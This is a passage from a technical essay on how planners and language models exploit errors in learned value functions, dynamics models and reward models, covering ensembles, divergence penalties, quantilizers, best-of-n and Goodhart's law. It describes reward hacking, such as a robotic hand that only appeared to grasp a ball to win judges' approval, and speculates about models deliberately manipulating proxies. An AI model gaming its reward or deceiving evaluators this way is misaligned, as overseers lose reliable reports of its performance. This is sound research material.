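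Shared errors limit how much a larger ensemble can reduce selection bias. Suppose a planner compares 1,000 plans that are all worth 0, and each model's error has a standard deviation of 1. If a share ρ of the error variance is common to all K models, the error of their average prediction has a standard deviation of √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/K). The selection bias is 3.24 times this, where 3.24 is the expected maximum of 1,000 independent standard normal draws.

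| Members | Bias with independent errors | Bias with half the variance shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.24 | 3.24 |
| 5 | 1.45 | 2.51 |
| 20 | 0.72 | 2.35 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2.29 |

A penalty for disagreement does not remove the remaining bias, because shared errors produce no disagreement. It can even steer the planner towards these errors, since it lowers the scores of plans on which the models differ but not of plans on which they all make the same error. Suppose each of the five models in the earlier example still misjudges one bad plan in 1,000, and all five share half of these errors. Then about one bad plan in 2,000 appears to succeed in every model, and a planner that compares 9,000 bad plans has a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one such plan.

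In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found a related failure in the type of world model used by Dreamer, a family of algorithms that learn from camera images. Such a model represents each situation by a latent state, a list of numbers it computes from the images. The researchers trained these models on four simulated control tasks, five times per task, and added an ensemble of five networks that predicted the next latent state. They then simulated 50 steps from familiar and unfamiliar starting points.

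The ensemble's disagreement was a reliable sign of uncertainty about a single step. Over a longer simulation, however, the model tended to drift from an unfamiliar state back towards familiar ones, even when the real environment did not. Suppose a robot is falling over, but the model predicts normal running after a few steps. All the members were trained on plenty of running, so they agree about what follows, and the measured uncertainty drops while the true error remains large. In contrast, when an ensemble that predicted a half-cheetah's joint positions and speeds started from an unfamiliar state, its predictions became unstable and its uncertainty stayed high.

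If the familiar states also have high rewards, as in normal running, the model overestimates the return. Berger and colleagues caution that their evidence for the drift itself is partly qualitative, because it comes from two-dimensional plots of the latent states. But Tian and colleagues saw something similar in a different kind of world model, where nearly all the failing plans in the Wall task had predicted final states that looked familiar. Frauenknecht and colleagues regard uncertainty in latent models as an open problem, so Infoprop's success on the one-wheeled robot may not carry over to planners that use camera images.

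### Penalties of the wrong size

Even when ensemble members make different mistakes, how much they disagree may not match the size of the error. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) points out that MOPO uses ensemble-based heuristics rather than a true upper bound on the model's error. Yu and colleagues advise a larger λ if u underestimates the error and a smaller one if u overestimates it. It is hard to tell which is the case from a fixed dataset, because the data contain no results for the plans in question.

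A badly matched penalty can greatly reduce performance, as the hopper's scores with expert data show. The theory suggests that MOPO should do about as well as the policy behind the data, yet it scored 23.7 where imitation scored 111.9. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) reports that MOPO often fails to recover expert performance even when the dataset contains it. The scores alone do not show whether the penalty was too large overall or fell on the wrong actions.

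MOReL can forgo good plans too. Kidambi and colleagues note that it may mark an action as unknown even when the model predicts its outcome accurately, because the algorithm cannot confirm the accuracy. They also prove that if the best policy visits states missing from the data, then in the worst case any algorithm that learns only from those data falls short of that policy by nearly as much as MOReL's bound allows.

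A penalty also cannot prevent every reversed ranking. The proof in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* covers penalized returns too, because they are still ratios of polynomials, so some worse policy will outrank a better one in almost any penalized model. If the penalty is large enough to satisfy MOPO's assumption, the chosen policy earns at least its penalized score, but the penalty may have led the planner to reject a much better policy.

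## Limiting how far and how hard the planner searches

Disagreement within an ensemble does not reveal errors that all its members share. Even without finding these errors, a designer can limit how much the planner exploits them by restricting the search, without changing the value function or dynamics model. However, a restricted search also improves decisions less where the scores are right.

### Short rollouts from real states

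A rollout is a sequence of steps simulated in the dynamics model. If a task lasts 1,000 steps and every rollout begins at the start, rollouts reach late states only after hundreds of predictions, each of which can add error. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduces MBPO, an algorithm that starts rollouts from states the agent has visited in the real environment, at any point in an episode. It simulates k steps from each state and trains a policy on the results. MBPO does not plan at each decision, but it limits model error in the same way as a short search.

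Their bound on the policy's true return has one term that shrinks with k and one that grows. It simplifies to

true return ≥ predicted return − 2 r_max [ γ^k ε_π / (1 − γ)² + k ε_m / (1 − γ) ]

Here r_max is the largest reward, and ε_π measures how much the current policy's action probabilities differ from those of the policy that collected the data. ε_m is the model's error under the current policy. One more step improves the bound if γ^k ε_π is larger than ε_m. With γ = 0.99 and ε_π = 0.10, the best k is 69 if ε_m is 0.05, 11 if it is 0.09, and 0 if it is 0.10 or more.

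The recorded data can be used to measure the model's error only under the old policy. If we assume the worst case, in which the change of policy adds 2ε_π to this error, the best k is always 0, which means not using the model at all. Janner and colleagues therefore measured how fast the error grows as the policy changes. It grew more slowly when the model was trained on more data, and they used this to justify short rollouts.

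On the one-legged hopper, the best schedule raised the rollout length k from 1 to 15 steps during training, but keeping k at 1 preserved much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps did worse, although the model was still fairly accurate at that length, and rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate for effective learning. The policy's returns in the model closely tracked its real returns, so there was little sign that it was exploiting the model's errors.

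A short rollout relies on the value function for everything after its last step. With γ = 0.99, an overestimate at the end of a rollout is discounted to 95 per cent of its size if the rollout is 5 steps long, and to 8 per cent if it is 256 steps long. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) studied agents that learn from a fixed dataset without a penalty for uncertainty. Their algorithm routinely used rollouts of 64 to 512 steps, while versions with short rollouts failed because they severely overestimated values. The algorithm matched leading pessimistic methods overall on 33 datasets and set new records on seven.

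The long rollouts worked partly because the algorithm stopped each one when the ensemble's disagreement passed a threshold. Infoprop, which Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2025) introduced in *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, uses a similar rule. A fixed short length is cruder because it cuts off reliable and unreliable rollouts alike, and it can do so before they reach any reward. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) compared rollouts of 10, 25 and 50 steps for training robot policies that get a reward only when they succeed, and the 50-step rollouts worked best.

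Short rollouts do not help if the model is badly wrong about a single step. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL*, examined seven control tasks on which MBPO had done no better than a random policy, even with one-step rollouts. In the humanoid standing task, the model had learned to predict rewards near zero because the next-state targets dominated its training, and the value function then became far too low. Rescaling the training targets and predicting the next state directly, instead of the change from the current one, let MBPO beat SAC, which is MBPO without the simulated data, on five of the seven tasks.

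### Replanning after each step

A planner can also look far ahead but execute only the first action of its plan, observe the result and plan again, as PETS and Dream-MPC do. This replaces the predicted state with the real one before errors build up. In the earlier cube example, the model overestimates each push by 0.2 centimetres. If the robot measures the cube's position after every push, its prediction for the next push is off by only 0.2 centimetres.

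Replanning corrects the state but not the model or the value function. If the model wrongly predicts success for one odd combination of movements, the robot tries it and fails, and the next search finds the same plan with the same false score. The robot may keep repeating it unless the model learns from the failure or the search happens to miss that plan. The chess programs that Berliner observed also searched again before every move, and they still repeatedly gave away material to delay a loss.

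Replanning doesn't restrict which plans the search can find, but it requires a new search for every action. It also comes too late if the first action does permanent damage, such as knocking the cube off the table.

### Penalizing departures from familiar behaviour

Another restriction keeps the planner close to a reference policy p, such as the policy that collected the training data. The planner chooses action probabilities π(a) that maximize

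Σ π(a) Q(a) − β Σ π(a) ln( π(a) / p(a) )

Q(a) is the estimated value of action a. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of π from p, and β sets the strength of the penalty. AlphaZero's search approximates a similar objective with the two policies swapped inside the divergence. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the version here as the most common way to restrain the training of language models.

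The solution is

π\*(a) = p(a) e^(Q(a)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of p(a) e^(Q(a)/β) over all actions, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To prove this, take logarithms and rearrange to get Q(a) = β ln( π\*(a) / p(a) ) + β ln Z. Putting this into the objective leaves

β ln Z − β Σ π(a) ln( π(a) / π\*(a) )

The first term does not depend on π. The sum in the second term is the divergence of π from π\*, which is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*.

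Suppose actions A, B and C have reference probabilities of 0.40, 0.59 and 0.01. A is worth 0.8 and B is worth 0.4, and both estimates are correct. C is worth 0 but is estimated at 1.0.

| Penalty | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Estimated value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy only | 40% | 59% | 1% | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Strong, β = 0.5 | 59% | 39% | 2% | 0.65 | 0.63 |
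| Medium, β = 0.2 | 79% | 16% | 5% | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Weak, β = 0.05 | 42% | 0% | 58% | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| None | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

As the penalty weakens, the planner first gains by moving from B to A and then loses by moving from A to C. In the reference policy, C is 40 times less likely than A. *GARDO* (2025) gives the general formula, which multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by exp(Δ/β), where Δ is the difference between their estimates. C's estimate is 0.2 higher than A's, so the odds of C relative to A rise by a factor of 1.5 at β = 0.5 and 55 at β = 0.05.

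If C really were worth 1.0, the planner would get 0.65 under the strong penalty instead of 1.00. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that an action with zero probability under the reference policy stays at zero however good it is. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) explains that when the reference policy is weak, a strong penalty limits performance, but a weak penalty lets the exploitation return.

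The penalty fails when the reference policy already makes the mistake. Suppose the reference probabilities are 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30. Even the strong penalty then raises C's probability from 0.30 to 0.48, and the true value falls from 0.40 to 0.34. No value of β would help, because the action with the highest estimate always gets at least its reference probability. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) states more generally that the penalty limits the size of the change in behaviour but not its direction.

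Some recent work tries to do without the penalty. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that language models trained on a deliberately pessimistic reward model did not need the penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) instead steers training towards policies whose score barely changes when the policy changes slightly, because under certain assumptions scores tend to be more accurate there. But this correction is calculated from the same faulty score, as *Verifier Errors in RLVR* notes, so it can't detect an overrated action whose score is stable.

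### Choosing at random among the best options

Jessica Taylor proposed a planner, called a quantilizer, that does not always take the highest-scoring option, as described in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2015). It starts from a base distribution D over plans, such as the plans that people tend to carry out. It ranks the plans by estimated value, keeps the top ones that together make up a fraction q of D's probability, and picks one of these at random in proportion to their probabilities under D. At q = 1 it imitates D, and as q approaches 0 it approaches ordinary maximization over the plans in D.

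Keeping a fraction q of the probability and scaling it back up to 1 multiplies each kept plan's probability by at most 1/q. The quantilizer's probability of choosing plan a therefore satisfies Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q. If c(a) is a hidden cost that is never negative, then

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a) c(a)

The expected cost is at most 1/q times the cost of following D, whatever the costs are and wherever they fall.

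Suppose D contains 1,000 equally likely plans whose estimated values are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The top-ranked plan has a hidden cost of 1,000, and the others have none.

| Choice | Average estimated value | Expected hidden cost |
|---|---|---|
| Any plan from D | 0.50 | 1 |
| Top 10 per cent | 0.95 | 10 |
| Top 1 per cent | 0.995 | 100 |
| Highest-scoring plan | 1.00 | 1,000 |

Choosing from the top 10 per cent gives most of the available improvement. Narrowing the choice to the top 1 per cent adds only 0.045 but multiplies the expected cost by ten. Taylor also proved that quantilizers are optimal among strategies that limit cost in this way.

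A quantilizer uses only the ranking of the estimates. In the three-action example with the original reference policy, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 chooses C with probability 10 per cent and A with probability 90 per cent, for a true value of 0.72. Raising C's estimate from 1 to 100 would not change these probabilities, whereas a planner using a divergence penalty with β = 0.5 would then put almost all the probability on C.

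Many sampling-based planners already have a similar guarantee. If a planner draws n plans from D and takes the best, the probability of any given plan is at most n times its probability under D, so the expected cost is at most n times that of a single draw from D. The cross-entropy method loses this guarantee after its first round, because it then samples around the best plans from the previous round.

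The guarantee also weakens over repeated decisions. If the planner quantilizes each action separately with q = 0.1, a particular sequence of two actions can become 100 times as likely as under D, and a sequence of ten actions 10 billion times as likely. Quantilizing over whole plans keeps the factor at 10, but it requires a base distribution over whole plans. That distribution must also be safe enough. If people following D cause a disaster once in 20 attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.05 could cause one every time.

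*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee depends on the direction of the errors, because it requires a limit on how far the estimates can be too low. Without that limit, D may perform well because of actions whose benefits the estimate leaves out, and a quantilizer may discard those actions.

Carey tested quantilizers trained on human demonstrations in three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. In one task, a hopper was rewarded for leaning forward, and an ordinary learning agent leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers did better than the ordinary agent on the true reward in all three tasks. Compared with plain imitation of the demonstrations, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better on the hopper, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two tasks. One of those two, a pinball game, was the only task in which the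 guarantee applied. The trained networks only approximated the quantilizer in the theorem, which may explain the result.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that limiting optimization in this general way weakens planning even where the scores are right, and that the safety gained is probably not worth the lost performance.

### Tuning the amount of search

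A designer can also plot the quality of a planner's decisions against its search budget and choose the budget where quality peaks. The designer needs to measure quality by real results, such as success rates in the real task, because the planner's own scores usually keep improving past the peak.

For planners that sample n candidates and take the best, the peak is fairly easy to find. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, prove that as n grows, the expected true value either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. Suppose each candidate's true value equals its rank on a scale from 0 to 1, except that the top 5 per cent are overrated and worth nothing. The expected true value of the choice is then

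n/(n + 1) × 0.95^(n + 1)

This is 0.45 for one sample, peaks at 0.62 for four, and falls to 0.52 for ten and 0.07 for fifty. If only the top 1 per cent were overrated, the peak would be at about ten samples. HedgeTune, an algorithm by Khalaf and colleagues, estimates the best number of samples from a set of candidates that have both an estimated and a true score.

In tree search, accuracy can fall with depth and then rise again. In Nau's long board-splitting games, it mostly fell as depth increased but became perfect once the search neared the end of the game. A designer who stopped testing at the first fall would have chosen a depth of 1.

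A single budget is also a compromise between problems that need different amounts of search. When Tian and colleagues planned with DINO-WM on the Wall task, the search found a working plan at some point in 82 per cent of the problems, but stopping every search after the same number of iterations solved at most 56 per cent. The best budget can change when the model improves, as Jiang and colleagues found for planning horizons, so the designer has to repeat the measurements.

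Tuning how much the planner searches cannot help if it makes the mistake at every feasible search budget. KataGo lost less often to the cyclic attack when it searched more, but it still lost most games at the largest budget tested.

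## Searching hard against a proxy objective

KataGo misjudges some positions, but the rules of Go define exactly what counts as a win. Developers of language models have no such rule for what counts as a helpful answer, so they train a reward model. People compare pairs of answers, and a network learns to give the preferred answer the higher score. This score is a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that a system optimizes in place of what its designers want.

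Searching for answers with high reward-model scores resembles searching a game tree for high leaf scores. The argument that both go wrong in the same way has four steps:

1. A learned score approximates what people want, but with errors.
2. Optimization selects options with high scores.
3. The higher the score, the larger the share of it that comes from error.
4. Beyond some point, more optimization therefore lowers the true value of the chosen option.

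Searching harder for high scores does not necessarily increase the share of the score that comes from error. Suppose each learned score is the sum of a true value and an error, which are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On average, half of any score is then true value, so an option that scores 2 has an expected true value of 1, and an option that scores 6 has an expected true value of 3. The gap between score and true value widens, but the chosen option still improves on average. Expected true value falls only if the errors among the highest scores depart from this pattern.

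### Four versions of Goodhart's law

In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four versions of Goodhart's law, each a way a measure can fail once it becomes a target. All four have counterparts in planning.

Regressional Goodhart occurs when the proxy equals the goal plus noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. In planning, this is the selection bias known as the optimizer's curse. *Embedded Agency* describes regressional Goodhart as the easiest form of Goodhart to beat, because Bayesian shrinkage corrects it.

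In extremal Goodhart, optimization leads to unusual cases where the proxy and the goal are no longer correlated. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, describe a reward model that learns to favor longer answers from ordinary examples, and then gives higher scores to answers far too long to be useful. The same kind of failure occurs when a planner exploits a dynamics model by choosing actions larger than any in the training data, as on the Wall task.

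In causal Goodhart, the proxy correlates with the goal but does not cause it. For example, informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer does not make it informative. The horizon effect also fits this description. The material left at the search's depth limit usually indicates who will win, but sacrificing a pawn can delay the loss of a bishop past that limit, which raises the score without saving the bishop.

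Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent that exploits the proxy. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) gives the example of French colonial Hanoi, where the authorities paid a bounty for rat tails, so rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed. The adversary that beats KataGo similarly steers the game towards positions KataGo overrates.

A single failure can involve more than one version of Goodhart's law. KataGo's misjudgement of loops is an extremal failure, because loops are rare in its training games, and it is also an adversarial one when an opponent exploits it.

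### The rise and fall of true reward

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI made the standard measurements of this effect, using models from the GPT-3 series. Human judgements of so many answers would have cost too much, so the researchers instead used the score from a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold reward. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the larger model's comparisons of answers.

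One of their two ways of optimizing was best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers and the system returns the one with the highest proxy score. A larger n moves the returned answers further from the model's usual ones. Gao and colleagues measured this shift by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which they took to be ln n − (n − 1)/n, and found that the gain in gold reward followed

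gain = d(α − βd), where d = √( ln n − (n − 1)/n )

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β), where the derivative α − 2βd is zero, and the peak gain is α²/(4β). At twice that distance, the gain is back to zero. The table shows the curve for the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Samples n | Divergence | d | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
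| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

The decline is slow because divergence grows only with the logarithm of the number of samples. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results with up to 1,000 samples, then found that it held with up to 60,000.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gold reward peaked later and higher. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Gao and colleagues attribute β mostly to extremal Goodhart, because regressional Goodhart with normally distributed noise would never make the gold reward fall.

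The numbers in these results are out of date, since the models were far weaker than today's. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000, drew up to 8,192 answers per prompt, and recorded the peak gain for each proxy.

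The peak rose roughly in line with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2 per cent of the variation and a formula in ln M explained 99.0 per cent, so the exact shape is uncertain. For the two larger proxies, the square root fit better in statistical tests when the comparisons contained no errors. Under either formula, the gain grows slowly as comparisons are added. If it were exactly proportional to √(ln M), 500 times as many comparisons would raise it by only 40 per cent.

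Aouad and colleagues explain this with a model in which the true values of answers are independent normal draws. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and give no information about the rest. The best of 2M draws lies at most about √(2 ln 2M) standard deviations above the average, so no method can gain more than that. The same expression gave the selection bias of a large search tree, but here it limits a gain in true value.

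In this theory the gain levels off and never falls, because the proxy scores each answer at its expected true value given the comparisons. Selecting on such estimates adds no bias, as with Smith and Winkler's correction. Real reward models are not calibrated this way. The theory also suggests letting the divergence grow in proportion to ln M, which for best-of-n means increasing the number of samples roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons.

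### Weak and strong reward models

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, derive the rise and fall from a bound on regret. Let ε be the reward model's root-mean-square error on the language model's ordinary answers, and let C measure how rare good answers are among them. With rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound is

regret ≤ C/n + ε√n

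The first term covers the risk that the samples contain no good answer, and the second covers the risk of choosing an overrated one. Best-of-n makes any answer at most n times as likely as it is in a single sample, so the mean squared error in the chosen answer's score is at most nε², and the average error is at most ε√n.

With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.27 at 50 samples, 0.19 at 159, 0.33 at 1,000 and 1.00 at 10,000. Huang and colleagues prove that actual regret grows in proportion to √n in some problems. But the bound accounts for errors only by their size, and an error shared by every answer would raise ε without changing which answer is chosen. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) questions whether this measure of error is the right one, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it may make their bounds too cautious.

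In the experiments, the results depend heavily on the reward model. The table gives the percentage change in the accuracy of Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, with up to 8,192 samples per problem. GSM8K contains school-level word problems, and MATH contains harder competition problems. The pessimistic method accepts answers at random, with a probability that rises with the score above a threshold, so it does not always return the top-scoring answer. Its guarantee does not worsen as n grows.

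| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-n | GSM8K, pessimistic | MATH, best-of-n | MATH, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6 | +0.9 | +3.3 | +3.4 |
| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | +4.1 | +5.6 | +15.4 | +18.4 |
| Llama-RM, 3 billion | +12.1 | +12.0 | +41.7 | +41.5 |
| Armo-RM, 7 billion | +13.1 | +12.4 | +21.7 | +26.7 |

Only the weakest reward model, OASST, made the answers worse than no selection. Best-of-n with OASST lowered accuracy by 5.6 per cent on both GSM8K and the mathematics and chemistry questions from a third test, MMLU, though the MMLU figure is much less certain. Accuracy rose in the other cases, but it might have risen more with fewer than 8,192 samples. Many of the differences between the two methods were too small to be statistically reliable.

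*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same rise and fall for best-of-n on GSM8K and also uses pessimism as a remedy. Khalaf and colleagues prove that true reward changes direction at most once as n grows, which also allows a steady rise, a steady fall, or a fall followed by a rise. They trained proxies with 44 million parameters on up to 80,000 comparisons, in some runs with a quarter of the labels wrong. When a proxy disagreed with the gold reward throughout, it was best not to select among samples at all.

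### Tree search over reasoning steps

A language model can also search over unfinished solutions, using a network called a verifier to choose which ones to continue. This is tree search with a learned evaluator, as in game programs.

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested beam search, a simple form of tree search. At each step, the program writes eight continuations of each partial solution it has kept, then keeps the ones the verifier scores highest. An outcome verifier estimates the probability that a partial solution will lead to the right answer, as a chess value function estimates the chance of winning. A step verifier judges whether the steps so far are correct.

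Yu and colleagues compared beam search with repeated sampling, in which the model writes the same number of complete solutions independently. They measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct solution. The table shows the difference in coverage, in percentage points, between beam search and repeated sampling on MATH problems with a 7-billion-parameter language model. Positive values favor beam search.

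| Difficulty | Outcome verifier, 1 solution | Outcome verifier, 32 solutions | Step verifier, 1 solution | Step verifier, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 5, absent from training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

Search guided by a verifier was better with a single solution but worse with 32, and it fell furthest behind on harder or unfamiliar problems. When search with the outcome verifier failed, 77 to 89 per cent of failures, depending on the model and problems, happened because the verifier had discarded every promising partial solution at some step.

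The comparison favours repeated sampling in one respect, because coverage counts a problem as solved if any of the 32 solutions is right, even though a user needs to know which one. Beam search's coverage still rose with more solutions, though more slowly, so the loss of its lead does not by itself show that more search did harm. In a second test, which gives stronger evidence of harm, the search kept eight partial solutions at each step, and having the verifier choose among more candidates did not improve coverage and sometimes lowered it.

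*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) attributes such losses in beam search to the scorer's overestimates. It links them to earlier work in which deeper tree search with a learned value function worsened decisions, and to the peak that Gao and colleagues found.

More samples can fail to help even without a learned scorer. Suppose a language model gives the right answer to a problem 30 per cent of the time and one particular wrong answer 40 per cent of the time. Ten samples will include the right answer 97 per cent of the time, but if the program returns the most common answer, drawing more samples makes it more likely to return the wrong one. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) describe this pattern more generally. Coverage, the chance that at least one sample is right, keeps rising with more samples, but the program stops getting better at selecting the right one. They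 conclude that the bottleneck is recognizing a right answer, not generating one.

Stronger scorers may move the peak or, in practice, remove it. The largest learned scorers that Huang, Yu, Aouad and their colleagues tested had about 7 billion parameters, so these experiments do not show where the peak lies for the leading models of 2026.

### When more optimization does no harm

Whether harder search lowers true value depends on how the proxy's errors are distributed. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which further optimization is useless, from a strong one, under which it is harmful. They prove that the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal determines which law applies. Kwa and colleagues similarly found that true value keeps rising when errors are independent and light-tailed,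 but that heavy-tailed ones can cancel the gain.

Whether errors are independent of true value matters as much as how heavy their tails are. If they are independent, a truly better answer is always at least as likely to rank first as a worse one. Heavy tails can then erase the gains from selection, but best-of-n still does at least as well on average as a random answer. So when selection with the OASST reward model lowered Phi-3-Mini's accuracy on GSM8K, the reward model's errors must have been related to correctness, with something about certain wrong answers earning them the highest scores.

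Kwa and colleagues prove that penalizing divergence from the original model also fails when errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the chance of an error above x is 1/x² for large x. A language model that gives an answer with an error above 1,000 once in 100 times, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average score by about 10 or more. Such answers originally had a probability of one in a million, so the divergence is about 0.08, less than half that of choosing the better of two samples. The average true value barely changes, because 99 per cent of the answers are the same. If the model chooses answers with even larger errors, but even more rarely, the divergence approaches zero.

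Kwa and colleagues searched for high-scoring answers by optimizing strings of text against Starling, a reward model with 7 billion parameters. Using the best string they found 1 per cent of the time would raise the average score by less than 0.03. Because the string was so improbable, using it this often would also produce a divergence of 13.35 from the original language model, more than choosing the best of 60,000 samples would. This kind of exploit was therefore not worthwhile against Starling, although a different search might have found better strings.

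An exact verifier removes the problem for whatever it checks. A proof checker accepts only valid proofs, so more attempts can only help. If a model proves a theorem once in 100 attempts on average, it has a 99 per cent chance of proving it at least once in 500 attempts. But if the checker is a learned verifier that accepts every valid proof and also 2 per cent of the invalid ones, only about a third of the accepted proofs are valid, however many attempts the model makes.

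Even an exact check covers only part of what people want. A program can pass every test in a suite and still fail on an input the suite omits, and a proof can be valid for a misstated theorem. Optimizing against the check can then produce solutions that pass it but miss the goal.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system pursuing a fixed and slightly wrong objective in a complex environment tends to cause a catastrophe. Under the same conditions, simple or random behaviour is safe, and limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount gives good results. But in Kwa and colleagues' favourable theorem, true value does not decline under harder optimization, because the proxy's errors are independent of true value. An objective that leaves out something people care about violates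 this independence assumption if the system can raise its score by sacrificing what is missing.

Gao and colleagues add that their formula may not hold for models capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately, which theirs were not. This is another reason not to extend their curve to much stronger systems.

### Errors that outcomes can correct

A wrong value function or a wrong reward function can lead a planner to rank a worse policy above a better one. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* treats such reversals as a single phenomenon, whether they come from wrong dynamics or a wrong reward. This view has practical support because several remedies apply to both kinds of error. Pessimism, limits on divergence and stopping near the peak all restrict selection, and they can work even when the source of the errors is unknown.

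Different errors may need different cures because acting exposes some of them and not others. In the Cube task, the world model LeWM sometimes predicted a successful grasp when the robot's arm had missed. Running the plan exposed the mistake, and retraining could then reduce it. Gao and colleagues mention a simulated robotic hand, trained from human feedback, that only appeared to grasp a ball but won the approval of the people judging it. Running that behaviour again would have produced more approval.

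In the Cube task, the goal was correct but the predictions about how to reach it were wrong, so the real outcome differed from the predicted one. For the robotic hand, the signal that defined success was wrong. A value function trained on that signal would predict approval more accurately, and a planner using it would get better at appearing to grasp the ball. More experience, a better dynamics model and a deeper search would all strengthen the wrong behaviour.

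Huang and colleagues prove that in some problems, every method of choosing among a language model's answers has a regret of at least ¼ε√C, no matter how many answers it draws. The method uses only the reward model's scores, which do not contain the information needed to do better. A chess search that reaches the end of the game does not have this problem, because the rules give the exact result.

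Outcomes do not always correct a value function. For that to happen, the agent has to visit the states it overrates, and planning can steer it away from them. A self-play opponent may also misjudge the same states. Developers can also correct a reward model's errors by collecting new human comparisons of the optimized model's answers and training a new reward model on them.

Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit of doing this repeatedly. For reinforcement learning, their fitted gain is d(α − β ln d). If developers cover the same total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the gain becomes

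d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

Each doubling of the number of rounds adds 0.69βd. This assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round, which they did not test. The formula must also fail when the rounds become very short. New comparisons do not change the loss from regressional Goodhart, because that loss is part of α.

They also bring the proxy closer only to what the judges report. If judges prefer answers that merely look right, as with the robotic hand, the new reward model learns the same preference in each round. The experiments with gold reward models cannot detect this problem, because they define the gold score as the truth. Correcting it requires giving judges more information, such as a second camera angle on the ball or the results of a test that runs the code.

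The right fix therefore depends on whether anyone can observe the true result, not on whether developers call the network a value function, a verifier or a reward model. The outcome verifiers that Yu and colleagues tested predict whether a solution will reach a known answer. When a verifier discards a good partial solution, completing that solution reveals the mistake and provides a new training example. A reward model for advice that takes years to prove right or wrong has no such check, and searching harder against it only finds more advice that scores well.
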